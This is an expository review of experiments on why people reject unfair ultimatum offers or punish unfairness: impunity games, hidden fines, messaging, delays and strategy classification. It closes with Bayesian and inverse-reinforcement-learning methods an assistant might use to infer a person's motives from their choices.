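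In the impunity game, a responder who turns down 2 dollars out of 10 gets nothing and leaves the proposer with 8. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, where α measures the responder's envy, accepting is worth 2 − 6α and refusing is worth −8α. Accepting is better by 2 + 2α, so the most envious responders have the most reason to take the money. Someone who wants retribution should also take it, since refusing costs the proposer nothing. A norm enforcer might still refuse in order to tell the proposer that the offer broke a rule. In the private impunity game, the proposer never learns of the refusal, which removes that reason too.

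Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues compared the three games in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009). Between 60 and 70 per cent of responders rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game, compared with 30 to 40 per cent in the impunity game. The rate was similar in the private version of the impunity game, where the proposer lost nothing from a refusal and did not learn of it. They took this as support for the theory that anger commits people to a course of action whatever its immediate consequences. A private refusal could also express a terminal preference about one's own conduct, such as not wanting to be a person who accepts insulting offers.

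In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Vincent Buskens and colleagues found far fewer refusals in the impunity game, where the rejection rate was 6.5 per cent, than in the ultimatum game, where it was 33.3 per cent. They had 156 students in Utrecht play 48 rounds with changing partners, switching between the two games every 12 rounds. Proposers could offer only an equal split or 80:20 and didn't know which game they were playing, so responders faced unfair offers equally often in both. Proposers learned only their total earnings, and only at the end. Since a refusal in the impunity game didn't change those earnings, they couldn't detect it.

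If anger alone made people refuse, there should have been at least as many refusals in the impunity game, because responders reported more anger there. Their average rating for an unfair impunity offer was 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, between "a little" and "moderately". Responders gave these ratings after all 48 games, so the ratings are weak evidence of what they felt at the time. However, Buskens and colleagues also measured frowning with electrodes on the faces of four responders in each session, and frowning at an offer didn't predict refusing it in the ultimatum game.

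Choices in a separate task about dividing money did predict refusals. Responders who chose prosocially in that task rejected 46 per cent of unfair ultimatum offers, compared with 27 per cent among the more individualistic. This suggests that the Utrecht refusals came more often from people who cared about fair outcomes or fair treatment. The result conflicts with Yamagishi's later finding that people who refuse are no more generous than others.

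### Why the impunity results disagree

Part of the gap arises because Yamagishi's responders rejected offers in the ultimatum game about twice as often as those in Utrecht. But the results still disagree after allowing for that, since refusals fell in the impunity game by roughly half in his experiments and by four fifths in Utrecht.

Yamagishi had attributed the low refusal rate in an earlier impunity experiment to its instructions, which avoided the terms "accept" and "reject". Buskens and colleagues used those terms and still saw few refusals. They suggest instead that some of Yamagishi's responders may have doubted that their decision affected a real proposer, because they answered lists of possible offers or received offers that the experimenters had selected. Such doubts would blur the difference between the impunity game and the ultimatum game. But they should also have made refusing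 an ultimatum offer less attractive, and responders often refused those offers.

An audience matters more than either study allowed for. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) noticed in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* that Yamagishi's participants had given their decisions to an experimenter in an envelope or entered them on a computer. The proposer would never learn of a private refusal, but participants could suspect that the experimenter would.

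Ma and colleagues therefore ran impunity games with 427 students in Hefei, China. Each student took an envelope of money into a cubicle and either kept the money or sealed it back inside. In some sessions an experimenter stood in the cubicle and watched. In others the student was alone, and then dropped the envelope into a ballot box among many others. These are the shares who refused 2 yuan out of 10:

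| | The proposer will learn of the refusal | The proposer will never learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| An experimenter watches | 59% | 58% |
| Nobody watches | 53% | 31% |

Refusals stayed above half with a single witness of either kind and fell substantially only when nobody would know. Many of the refusals in Yamagishi's private game may therefore have depended on feeling observed.

The remaining 31 per cent, or 26 of 83 students, gave up money that nobody would know they had refused. Ma and colleagues attribute this to negative emotions alone, but some of these refusals may have had nothing to do with unfairness. The students also filled in a form saying how they would respond to every possible split. In the fully private condition, 36 per cent said they would refuse 2 yuan out of 10, 24 per cent would refuse 8 out of 10, and 8 per cent would refuse an equal split. Some may have felt uneasy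 about taking a stranger's money, and others may have filled in the form carelessly. The difference between the refusal rates for unfair and equal splits is therefore a better measure of the response to unfairness. For the offer of 2 yuan, it is 28 percentage points.

Observation cannot explain the low refusal rate in Utrecht, where computers recorded every choice. The rate may be low because each Utrecht student received about 20 unfair offers, roughly half of them in the impunity game. Refusing 2 yuan once is a cheap way to keep one's self-respect, but refusing ten times costs ten times as much. Switching between the games also draws attention to what a refusal achieves. Yamagishi repeated the game in one of his studies and still found many refusals, so repetition is at best part of the explanation. Participants in Japan, China and the Netherlands may also differ, but none of these studies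 tested that.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of this literature, finds that responders generally reject unfair offers most often in the ultimatum game and least often in the impunity game. Many refusals therefore depend on the proposer losing something. Refusals that don't are less common, but they also occur outside the laboratory. For example, someone might throw away a voucher from a shop that once cheated them, giving up money even though the shop will never notice. An assistant that sees this has better evidence of a terminal preference than if the person had refused a price, because the person had nobody to influence.

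### Punishment the target never discovers

The impunity game removes the harm that a refusal does to the proposer. Testing whether people want the harm itself requires keeping the harm and removing the message to the other party. This is hard to do with an ultimatum offer, because a proposer whose money doesn't arrive can guess why. Crockett and colleagues instead used a punishment game in which the target could not tell a fine from bad luck.

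In each game, a punisher and a bystander entrusted 5 Swiss francs each to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money by a number between 2 and 6. The trustee then decided whether to return none, a quarter or half of one player's multiplied stake, while a computer decided for the other player. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it on fining the trustee, who lost 20 centimes for every 10 spent. The trustee knew neither how much money had come in nor how much the computer had sent back, so a low final payment could have many causes. The trustee learned of any fine by letter in "open" games. "Hidden" games had no such letter, and punishers had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this.

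The punishers were 111 young men in Zurich who each played 54 games with different people. In some games the computer made both transfers, so the trustee had not treated anyone badly. Someone who punishes to teach a rule should fine unfair trustees only in open games. Someone who wants retribution should fine them in hidden games too, but not when the computer made the transfers. Someone who dislikes inequality should pay to fine the trustee in all these cases, because the trustee is just as rich either way.

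The results showed that punishers had more than one motive. In hidden games, they fined trustees more when the trustees had returned nothing than when they had returned a fair amount, and more when the trustee had made the decision than when the computer had. This is strong evidence of retribution. Punishers also punished more often, and spent more, in open games than in hidden ones. Since the material damage was the same, they must have had another reason to spend more, most plausibly to tell the trustee that they had broken a rule.

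Victims spent more than onlookers on retribution, but the difference between open and hidden fines was not detectably larger for victims. Losing one's own money seems to strengthen the wish to hurt the wrongdoer but not the wish to instruct them. The evidence from hidden games is weaker for onlookers, who fined unfair trustees more often than fair ones, but the difference in the amount they spent narrowly missed statistical significance.

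The comparison probably understates retribution, as Crockett and colleagues acknowledge. It can hurt to learn that someone has fined you, so a vengeful punisher also has more reason to impose an open fine. Spending on hidden fines is therefore closer to a lower bound on retribution, and the extra spending on open fines is closer to an upper bound on norm enforcement.

*Does suffering suffice?*, a paper about the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, raises the different objection that people may punish in secret out of a habit of protecting their reputation, which persists even where reputation doesn't matter. The fines in Zurich were hidden from the trustee but not from the experimenters, and the Hefei experiment shows how much the experimenters' view can matter. Fines hidden from the trustee and submitted through a ballot box would be a stricter test.

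### What people say about their motives

After the games, the Zurich punishers rated their own motives on a five-point scale, giving retribution an average of 1.75 and deterrence 3.06. Crockett and colleagues then compared these ratings with what each person had done.

People who said they wanted to deter unfairness spent more on open fines than on hidden ones, with a correlation of 0.417. Ratings of retribution had almost no correlation (0.017) with retributive behaviour, measured as the extra amount people spent on hidden fines when the trustee, rather than the computer, had been unfair. People may not recognise their own wish for revenge, or may not want to admit it.

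Even the better correlation, 0.417, explains only about 17 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Suppose an assistant asks its owner whether they wrote an angry review of a plumber to warn other customers or to get even. Many owners would say it was a warning whatever their motive, since that is the more respectable answer. The assistant would learn more by noticing whether the owner also complains where neither the plumber nor any customer will read it.

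### Unfairness that nobody chose

The interpretation of a computer-made transfer depends on exactly what the computer does. In the Zurich experiment, the computer decided on the transfer but a person kept the money. Envy could still motivate a fine, but retribution could not, because the person had done nothing wrong. The small ultimatum games in which the proposer could only offer an 8/2 split used the same logic.

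Other experiments replace the human opponent with a computer. According to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*, responders reject unfair offers significantly less often when they believe they are playing against a computer. If no person receives the larger share, a refusal can't reduce anyone's lead, hurt a wrongdoer or teach a rule. The fall in refusals therefore shows that people don't refuse simply because 2 dollars is a small part of 10, but it can't show which of the other motives is missing. A computer that makes offers on behalf of a person is a more informative control.

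### A lesson for the wrongdoer or for everyone else

A fine can teach the person who pays it or warn others who hear about it. Twardawski and Hilbig (2020) tried to separate these aims in *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children*, with 238 German schoolchildren aged 9 to 12.

The children imagined watching another child, the distributor, share piggy banks with a third child, the receiver. Each bank held an unknown number of coins, so, as in Zurich, a fine could look like bad luck. In every round the distributor ended up with 24 coins, the receiver with 6 and the participant with 10. The participant could then spend coins to remove twice as many from the distributor. In the control round the distributor shared the banks equally and got more coins by luck. In the other three rounds the distributor gave away only two of the ten banks.

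| Round | Who learned of the fine | Average coins spent |
|---|---|---|
| Control: fair distributor with more luck | Nobody | 4.55 |
| Hidden: unfair distributor | Nobody | 5.10 |
| Private: unfair distributor | The distributor | 6.18 |
| Public: unfair distributor | A bystander, but not the distributor | 6.38 |

Comparing fines between pairs of rounds gives an estimate for each motive. Unfairness added 0.55 coins to the fine even when nobody would learn of it, which Twardawski and Hilbig interpret as retribution. Telling the distributor about the fine added another 1.08 coins, and telling the bystander instead added 1.28. All three differences were statistically significant.

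Even when the distributor had done nothing wrong, the children spent an average of 4.55 coins, almost three quarters of what they spent in the private round. This spending may reflect a dislike of inequality. But the study had no round in which the distributor was both fair and no richer than anyone else, so we cannot tell how much the children spent because they disliked the inequality and how much because spending coins was the only thing the game let them do.

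The study has other weaknesses. The children knew that the other players were imaginary, and the researchers didn't test whether the children had understood each round. Every child played the rounds in the order shown in the table, and average spending rose from each round to the next. The same pattern would appear if the children became more willing to spend as the game went on. The results fit the Zurich findings, but they would be weak evidence on their own.

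The public round resolves one objection to the Zurich experiment. The distributor never heard about the fine, so the extra 1.28 coins can't have hurt the distributor's feelings. They may have served to warn the bystander or to win the bystander's good opinion.

*Punishment*, a 2019 review of the many functions of punishment, describes research that bears on both possibilities. In one experiment, onlookers punished more when someone watched, even though the game was played only once and a warning could not benefit them. In another, people could punish partners who had failed to help them. They spent more on punishment when future partners would hear about their record, and those partners were more likely to help someone with a reputation for punishing. The second experiment comes closest to isolating a strategic threat, because it changed only whether the punishment could benefit the punisher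 later.

### Giving people another way to protest

If people refuse in order to tell the proposer something, they should refuse less often when they can say it directly. Xiao and Houser tested this in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior* with 296 students, who played a single ultimatum game over 20 dollars. In one version, responders could send the proposer a message along with their decision. Proposers had already made their offers and would never meet the responder again, so the message couldn't improve anyone's offer.

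Responders rejected 12 of 20 offers of a fifth or less (60 per cent) when they could not send messages, and 6 of 19 (32 per cent) when they could. For offers of exactly 4 dollars, they rejected 7 of 14 without messages and 3 of 15 with them. The groups are small, and Xiao and Houser used one-sided tests, which test only for a fall in refusals. The more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08 for the main difference, which misses the standard threshold for significance.

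The notes hint at the responders' motives. One responder who refused wrote, "You get nothing. Enjoy it, I know I will", which sounds like retribution. Another refused and told the proposer, "Treat everyone as you want them to treat you", which states a rule. Of the 19 responders with very low offers, 15 wrote something that independent readers classed as negative, and most of the 19 then took the money. Two of them wrote, "You are lucky I'm broke!"

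A message leaves the split as unequal as before, so it shouldn't satisfy someone who refuses for the sake of equality. It should partly satisfy a norm enforcer, and also someone who worries that accepting would look like admitting to a lower status. It might also satisfy a vengeful responder if the words hurt. The experiment suggests that about half of the refusals were partly messages, but it doesn't show what the senders hoped the messages would do.

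A larger study found a much smaller effect. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2023) used a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Participants could then pay to fine their partner, who was in fact a computer program. In the first experiment (203 people), half could first show their partner how they felt by choosing from a set of pictures. This made them slightly less likely to punish a partner who hadn't cooperated when they had.

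The second experiment (1,681 people) tested whether venting reduces punishment even if the partner never sees it. Some participants sent their partner an emoji, some chose an emoji that nobody else would see, and the rest did neither. Sending an emoji reduced this kind of punishment, though again only slightly. Choosing one in private did not, and it made people cooperate less and fine their partners more indiscriminately. By contrast, an earlier experiment by Dickinson and Masclet found less punishment after participants wrote messages they knew nobody would receive. The newer study is stronger evidence because it is large and compares the sent and private emojis directly. It supports the view that a protest has to reach its target to reduce punishment.

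The reduction may have been small partly because an emoji expresses less than a written note. Fines were also cheap, since each cent a participant spent removed ten from the partner, so there was little reason to look for a cheaper way to object. Whatever the reason, most people who wanted to punish still did so after expressing their feelings, so protest seems to be one motive among several and not the main one.

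A learning system can create the same confusion by accident. If the only button on a screen is "reject", people will use it to complain as well as to decline. Adding a way to complain while accepting would show which they meant.

### Making people wait

If refusals disappear after a ten-minute delay, they probably came from a passing feeling or from a decision that people had not yet thought through. The delay does not reduce the value of a threat or a rule, or weaken a settled dislike of inequality.

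In Grimm and Mengel's *Let me sleep on it* (2011), responders who answered at once accepted fewer than 20 per cent of low offers, while those who waited about ten minutes accepted 60 to 80 per cent. On these numbers, responders would have accepted at least half of the low offers they refused at once if they had waited about ten minutes.

In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Jörg Oechssler, Alexander Roider and Patrick Schmitz describe a large internet experiment with a 24-hour wait. Waiting reduced rejections when players were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when they were dividing ordinary sums of cash. Anger should fade in a day whatever the prize is, so the difference suggests that waiting works partly by giving people time to think about what they would lose, which matters more when the possible loss is large.

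Delays of a few seconds have yet another effect. In *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014) made 204 students wait between 1 and 15 seconds before answering each of 64 offers. Waiting made no detectable difference to how often they refused offers of 30 per cent or less, but it made them more likely to refuse 40 per cent. The students may have needed a moment to decide that a slightly unequal split was worth objecting to, and 15 seconds may be too short to get over an unfair offer.

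Ferguson and colleagues counted eight earlier studies of timing in the ultimatum game and found their results mixed. Some asked people to reconsider, which can suggest that their first answer was wrong. One gave people an unrelated task while they waited. Either the request or the task, rather than the passing of time, could explain a fall in refusals.

Experiments that make it harder to think also give inconsistent results. Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, list several in which deadlines, alcohol or lack of sleep led to more refusals, which suggests that refusing is the impulse and accepting is the considered choice. But they also describe an experiment that used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the right prefrontal cortex, which is thought to help people restrain selfish impulses. Participants in that experiment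 accepted more unfair offers, which suggests that accepting is the impulse.

Calvillo and Burgeno also gave students puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Students who solved more of them accepted unfair offers slightly more often. The correlations were 0.15 in one study and 0.14 in the other, which means puzzle scores accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in acceptance. In the second study, these students tended to accept offers of every size more often, so the link may have little to do with controlling anger at unfairness.

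Suppose an owner refuses a price in the evening and accepts it the next morning. An assistant can conclude that the refusal was not a firm policy, but not that it was a mistake, because the owner may have calmed down or may have grown tired of holding out. If the owner still refuses in the morning, that is better evidence of a lasting motive, but the motive could still be a threat, a rule or a preference.

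### The comparisons side by side

Each prediction below is for someone with a single motive. The predictions for strategic threats assume that the parties might meet again, although the results come mostly from one-off games.

| What changes | Terminal preference | Strategic threat | Norm enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal no longer costs the proposer anything | Refusals stop if the aim is equality or retribution, but continue if it is self-respect | Refusals mostly stop | Some continue if the proposer learns of them | Down from 60–70% to 30–40% in Yamagishi's experiments and from 33% to 7% in Buskens and colleagues |
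| Nobody at all learns of a refusal that costs the proposer nothing | No further change | Refusals stop | Refusals stop | 31%, compared with 53–59% when someone would know |
| The target never learns of the fine | No change | Fines stop unless others hear of them | Fines stop unless others hear of them | Fewer and smaller fines, but many remain |
| A computer makes the unfair choice and a person keeps the money | No change for equality or spite; retribution stops | Fines stop | Fines stop | Smaller fines in Zurich; 4.55 coins instead of 5.10 among children |
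| Future partners will hear of the punishment | No change | More punishment | More punishment if they need to learn the rule | More punishment |
| People can send a message as well | No change for equality; perhaps less retribution | Little change, since words alone are a weak threat | Fewer refusals and fines | Refusals down from 60% to 32% in a small study; fines slightly down in a large one |
| People have to wait | Passing anger fades; settled preferences stay | No change | No change | Far fewer refusals after ten minutes in one study; mixed results elsewhere |

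## Estimating the mix of motives, and what behaviour cannot reveal

If half of the punishers stop fining people when their choices are secret, every punisher may have mixed motives, or half may have one motive and half another. The average is consistent with both. Researchers who want to know how common each motive is have to observe the same people in several situations, and even then they need assumptions they can't get from the choices alone.

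### Six games for the same people

Claessens and colleagues had representative samples of 1,014 people in Britain and 996 in the United States play six one-off games. In each game another player either stole 20p or did nothing. Participants said in advance whether they would pay 10p to fine that player in each case, so each person made twelve decisions. The fine was 30p in five of the games and 10p in the other.

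The amounts below are in pence. The participant's money comes first, then the thief's, and in the last game the victim's.

| Game | Start | After a theft | After a theft and a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief stays poorer | 70, 10 | 50, 30 | 40, 0 |
| Theft makes them equal | 70, 30 | 50, 50 | 40, 20 |
| Same, but a computer decides on the theft | 70, 30 | 50, 50 | 40, 20 |
| Same, but the fine is only 10p | 70, 30 | 50, 50 | 40, 40 |
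| Thief ends up richer | 70, 50 | 50, 70 | 40, 40 |
| Thief robs someone else | 100, 70, 70 | 100, 90, 50 | 90, 60, 50 |

Each motive should produce a different pattern of payments. A person who wants equality pays only in the last two games, because in the others a fine widens the gap or leaves it unchanged. A person who wants to uphold a rule against stealing pays whenever somebody chose to steal. Claessens and colleagues defined nine such strategies and counted the people whose twelve decisions matched one of them exactly.

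| Strategy | Whom the person fines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Never punish | Nobody | 873 (43%) |
| Make everyone more equal | Thieves in the last two games | 136 (7%) |
| Avoid falling behind | Only the thief who ends up richer than the participant | 129 (6%) |
| Enforce a norm | Anyone who chose to steal | 24 (1%) |
| Deter | Anyone who chose to steal from the participant | 15 (1%) |
| Take revenge | Anyone who gained at the participant's expense, even by the computer's decision | 11 (1%) |
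| Improve one's relative position | Everyone, thief or not, unless the fine is only 10p | 4 (0.2%) |
| Get ahead | Thieves who have just drawn level, if the fine is 30p | 2 (0.1%) |
| Punish the innocent | Only players who did not steal | 0 |
| No exact match | | 816 (41%) |

Of the 321 people who punished in a way that matched a strategy, 265 followed one of the two levelling strategies (making everyone more equal, or not falling behind others).

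Occasional slips could explain many of the 816 people who matched no strategy. If everyone followed one of the nine strategies but slipped on 5 per cent of decisions, each person would have a 0.95¹², or 54 per cent, chance of making all twelve decisions correctly, and nearly half the sample would match nothing. Slips also put people in the wrong row. At that rate, of 1,000 people who meant never to punish, about 28 would slip only when the thief ended up richer and would look as if they wanted to avoid falling behind.

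But slips can't explain all the patterns outside the list, because some of them were common. Some people fined every thief in all six games, including the one where the computer decided. We would expect this from someone who wants both revenge and a rule against stealing, a combination that a list of single motives leaves out. Others fined only the thief who robbed someone else.

### Shares estimated from all the data

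To use everyone's answers, Claessens and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which strategies are hidden and people sometimes slip. For each decision,

chance of a fine = sum over strategies of (share of people using it × chance that it leads to a fine)

A person following a strategy is assumed to have a 95 per cent chance of imposing a fine when the strategy calls for one, and a 5 per cent chance otherwise. Under a tenth strategy, choosing at random, the chance is always 50 per cent. Never punishing was again estimated to be the most common strategy, followed by making everyone more equal. Norm enforcement and getting ahead came next. The ranking of getting ahead is surprising, because only two people had matched that pattern.

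The formula may explain this. As published, it treats each decision separately, so it uses the number of people who fined each target but not which fines came from the same person. Suppose that in one town, 20 per cent of people fine thieves in both of the last two games. In another, 20 per cent fine only the thief who ends up richer, and a different 20 per cent fine only the thief who robs someone else. Nobody else in either town punishes. The towns have different motives but the same fining rate in every game, so the formula gives the same result for both.

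Something similar happened when the researchers added a strategy of fining only the thief who robbed someone else. The estimated share of people who want equality for everyone fell, while the shares who follow the new strategy or want to avoid falling behind rose. Multiplying each person's twelve probabilities before summing across strategies would keep that person's answers together. Until someone does that, the exact matches are a better guide to which patterns go together.

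Even then, a pattern can have more than one explanation. The game in which the thief robs someone else is the only one with a third party, but it also has the largest gap between thief and victim (40p). People who paid only in that game may care about strangers, or they may object only to large gaps.

### What one-off games leave out

The 15 people in the "deter" row may want retribution. Nobody in these games could change how the target would treat them later, so people who punish purely as a threat had no reason to pay and are among the 873 who never punished. The study therefore doesn't show how many people use threats when they expect to meet again. Claessens and colleagues identified deterrence indirectly, by checking whether people who fined those who stole from them stopped when a computer made the decision. But someone who wants retribution for deliberate wrongs would stop then too.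 That person wouldn't fit the study's "revenge" strategy, which describes a wish to hurt whoever gained from one's loss, whether or not they did anything wrong.

People who never pay to punish may still want to. Of those who never punished, 72 per cent said they didn't want to pay to reduce anyone's bonus but would have done so for free. Punishing was worth something to them, but less than 10p.

Participants then rated possible reasons for their own behaviour. The ratings matched the estimated strategies for norm enforcement, equality for everyone, getting ahead, never punishing and choosing at random. For deterrence, revenge and avoiding falling behind, the link was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the Zurich experiment with hidden fines, by contrast, people who said they wanted to deter unfairness acted that way. The two studies measured deterrence differently, so it remains unclear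 whether people recognise this motive in themselves. People who said they had decided at random also tended to say they had wanted to punish players who did no harm (a correlation of 0.58), so some behaviour modelled as noise may be hostility.

Another 38 per cent of participants believed their decisions had no real consequences for anyone. That casts some doubt on the exact shares, although the British and American results were very similar.

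### Updating beliefs about one person

An assistant usually needs to know its owner's motives, and the share of people with each motive in a population is only a starting point. Bayes' rule can update that estimate using several of the owner's choices. Suppose the owner rejects a low offer from a stranger, accepts the same offer in an impunity game, and accepts it when a computer chose the split for a person who keeps the larger share. The numbers in this example are invented.

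| | Levelling | Threat | Norm enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of rejecting the low offer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance of accepting in the impunity game | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of accepting the computer's offer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The three chances multiplied | 0.162 | 0.128 | 0.240 |
| Updated probability | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

A threat is of little use against a stranger, so that motive rarely leads to a refusal. The chances of refusal under the other motives follow from the earlier comparisons. In the impunity game, a leveller has no reason to refuse, but a norm enforcer may do so in protest. A leveller still objects when a computer makes the unequal split, whereas a norm enforcer has no broken rule to object to.

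After the rejection alone, levelling and norm enforcement each have a probability of 0.43. The impunity game raises levelling to 0.54 and lowers norm enforcement to 0.30. The computer's offer then makes norm enforcement more probable than levelling. We get the last row by dividing each product by the sum of all three, 0.53.

The two decimal places overstate how certain the result is. If levellers accept computer-made offers 50 per cent of the time instead of 30, levelling leads at 0.42 and norm enforcement falls to 0.38. The starting probabilities matter even more. If we based them on the numbers of levellers, deterrers and norm enforcers who matched exactly in the six-game study, levelling would end up at about 85 per cent. Those numbers would make a poor prior because the games couldn't reveal threats, but they show how easily a prior can outweigh the evidence from three choices.

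Multiplying the chances also assumes that, for a given motive, the choices are independent. They aren't if the owner was tired that afternoon and accepted everything. The 0.45 is the probability that the owner is a norm enforcer, assuming they have exactly one of these motives. It doesn't mean that norms account for 45 per cent of the refusal. To estimate the mix of motives in one person, we need a model that allows several at once.

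### Weights instead of types

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, used such a model to study how people learn what others care about. Their games were dictator games with two options, so nobody could refuse or retaliate. They compared 476 formulas for the chooser's preferences, including this one:

U = a × x^γ + b × y^γ − α × max(y − x, 0)^γ − β × max(x − y, 0)^γ

Here x is the chooser's payoff and y is the other player's. The weights a and b measure self-interest and altruism, α and β measure envy and guilt as before, and γ determines whether large amounts count more than proportionally. With a = 1, b = 0 and γ = 1, this is Fehr and Schmidt's formula. An observer starts with a range of beliefs about the weights and updates them after each choice using Bayes' rule, assuming that choosers are noisily rational.

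Stanley and colleagues had 83 students watch four computer players with fixed preferences and predict their next choices. A single choice seldom revealed a player's preferences. The utilitarian, selfish and competitive players all favoured an option that gave the chooser 4 points more and the other player 2 points more. Another option left the chooser 2 points worse off and the other player 4 points worse off, much like a costly punishment. The competitive player favoured it, but so did the fourth player, which was programmed to prefer less for itself.

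The model that updates weights predicted the students' answers far better than models that sort people into a few types, such as good and evil. The comparison favoured the first model, because the researchers fitted its starting beliefs to the students but kept those of the type models fixed. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier finding that people who learn a Teacher's preference for equality infer envy and guilt weights.

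In a second experiment, 73 students played with each other. They valued their own payoffs about three times as much as other people's. About 27 per cent seemed to prefer that others got less, and 16 per cent seemed to prefer getting less themselves. The students received course credit instead of money and had at most eight seconds for each decision, so carelessness may explain some of that 16 per cent.

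In simulations, observers' starting beliefs strongly affected how well they learned to estimate altruism. After 25 rounds, the estimates of observers who started with open minds had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the true values. For observers who started out confident, the correlations were mostly near zero or negative. A system that is sure its owner is merely bargaining could therefore watch many refusals and learn very little from them.

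Dictator games rule out threats, so they can help to interpret refusals elsewhere. If someone's choices as a dictator show no envy, but they refuse an offer of 2 dollars out of 10 from a person they will meet again, envy is a poor explanation for the refusal.

### Learning rewards from bargaining data

In *A Cultural Decision-Making Model for Negotiation based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Nouri, Georgila and Traum applied reward learning to the ultimatum game to find out why offers and refusals differ between countries. People might have different goals, or they might have the same goals and adapt to different conventions. For example, a selfish proposer offers more where responders refuse more.

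The researchers took their data from an earlier experiment in the United States, Japan, Israel and Yugoslavia. For each country, they built simulated proposers and responders that reproduced the recorded offers and refusals. A learning program then played five rounds against them. The program began with random behaviour. It then repeatedly compared its results with the human data, adjusted the weights in its reward and learned the best behaviour for that reward, until the match was close. The reward could depend on the player's own gain, the other player's gain, the ratio of the two gains, the smaller gain and each player's accumulated wealth.

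Nouri and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For American responders it was 0.10 with the learned reward, 0.37 with a reward for money alone and 0.61 with random weights. The learned reward also had the lowest divergence for every other country and role. For responders, money alone is an easy baseline to beat, since someone who wants only money never turns it down. Their longer account, *Culture-specific models of negotiation for virtual characters* (2014), also describes setting the weights by hand from a well-known theory of national cultures, which did not always produce realistic behaviour.

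They conclude that cultures differ in their goals. Their results for proposers give this some support, but their results for responders are evidence against it. The American responder model matched the refusals in Japan, Israel and Yugoslavia better than the models trained on those countries' own data. They also trained new responders with a reward learned from Israeli data. For the United States and Japan, this reward did as well as the one learned from the country's own data, and for Yugoslavia it did only slightly worse. One set of goals can therefore account for most of the refusals in this dataset.

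Two features of the method limit what it can show about motives. First, the simulated proposers never changed their offers in response to a refusal, so refusing could not bring better offers later. The program therefore had to attribute every refusal to something the responder wanted in that game or from the wealth built up so far. That may be harmless for games between strangers, but with the owner who keeps refusing the same dealer, the method would treat every bargaining tactic as a value. Second, the program paired each possible outcome with an action, so it could assign a reward to refusing itself, which can reproduce the refusals without explaining them.

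### Many rewards for the same behaviour

More data would not have solved the second problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that if we know only how a person behaves in one environment, we can change their supposed reward in certain ways without changing the behaviour it predicts.

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

The reward r depends on the situation s and the action a. The next situation is s′, E is the average over the possible next situations, and δ is how much the person values the future. Φ can be any bounded function that gives each situation a number. The change moves value from one moment to another.

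Suppose, for example, that refusing is worth 3 dollars to someone in itself. If Φ is −3 for the situation "known as someone who refuses" and zero elsewhere, and δ is 1, then refusing becomes worth nothing in itself and having the reputation becomes worth 3 dollars. The first reward describes a terminal preference and the second something like a strategic threat. They predict the same choices as long as every refusal brings the reputation, and predict different choices only when the offer is secret.

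Researchers often remove the ambiguity by fixing part of the reward in advance. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is exactly identifiable if we know some way of behaving that is worth zero on average in every situation. In bargaining, we can't simply assume that walking away is worth zero, because whether it has value is what we want to find out. The same paper mentions a more useful result: if a learner sees behaviour in environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences, what it learns will carry over to new environments, even if the reward is not fully identified.

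Games add further ambiguity, because each player's best choice depends on the other's. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, study what an observer can infer from a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Many payoffs fit the same equilibrium, including payoffs of zero for everyone, since players who are indifferent to every outcome have no reason to change. Barbara and colleagues therefore estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit and leave the choice among them for later.

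Even the set can be hard to find. A responder who always refuses 2 dollars must value refusing at least as much as accepting. A responder who deliberately accepts once in a thousand times must value the two equally, because in an exact equilibrium people mix two actions only if they are indifferent between them. An observer would need about 3,000 offers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one acceptance, and until one appears the two responders look identical. As the rare action becomes rarer, the number of observations needed grows without limit. Barbara and colleagues show that the problem becomes manageable if players' choices can be slightly worse than their best option, or if players use each of their actions often enough.

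The noisy-rational model avoids both difficulties. It treats one acceptance in a thousand as a slip, and it predicts that people who care about nothing will choose at random, which a steady refuser plainly doesn't do. Both results depend on an assumption about how people make mistakes.

Beliefs also make it hard to infer motives from refusals. Castillo, Cross and Freer, who test theories of choice in bargaining games, cite Charles Manski's point that we cannot identify how people decide without knowing what they believe. For example, a selfish responder who expects many more rounds can look like an envious one. A record of refusals therefore needs to include what people expected.

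### When the other side never varies

An assistant may not need to know its owner's or a rival's exact reward, as long as its estimate leads to good decisions. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, show that an estimate can fail to do even that. In their games, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. For example, a park ranger might choose how often to patrol each area, and a poacher then chooses where to hunt. The ranger wants to learn the poacher's goals to patrol better.

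There is a proof that in some games, a leader who sees responses to only one strategy can't be confident of getting its losses below a certain level, however many responses it sees. A simpler case shows why. A dealer who offers 2 dollars out of 10 a thousand times learns precisely how often people refuse 2 dollars, but not whether they would take 3, which the dealer needs to know to improve the next offer.

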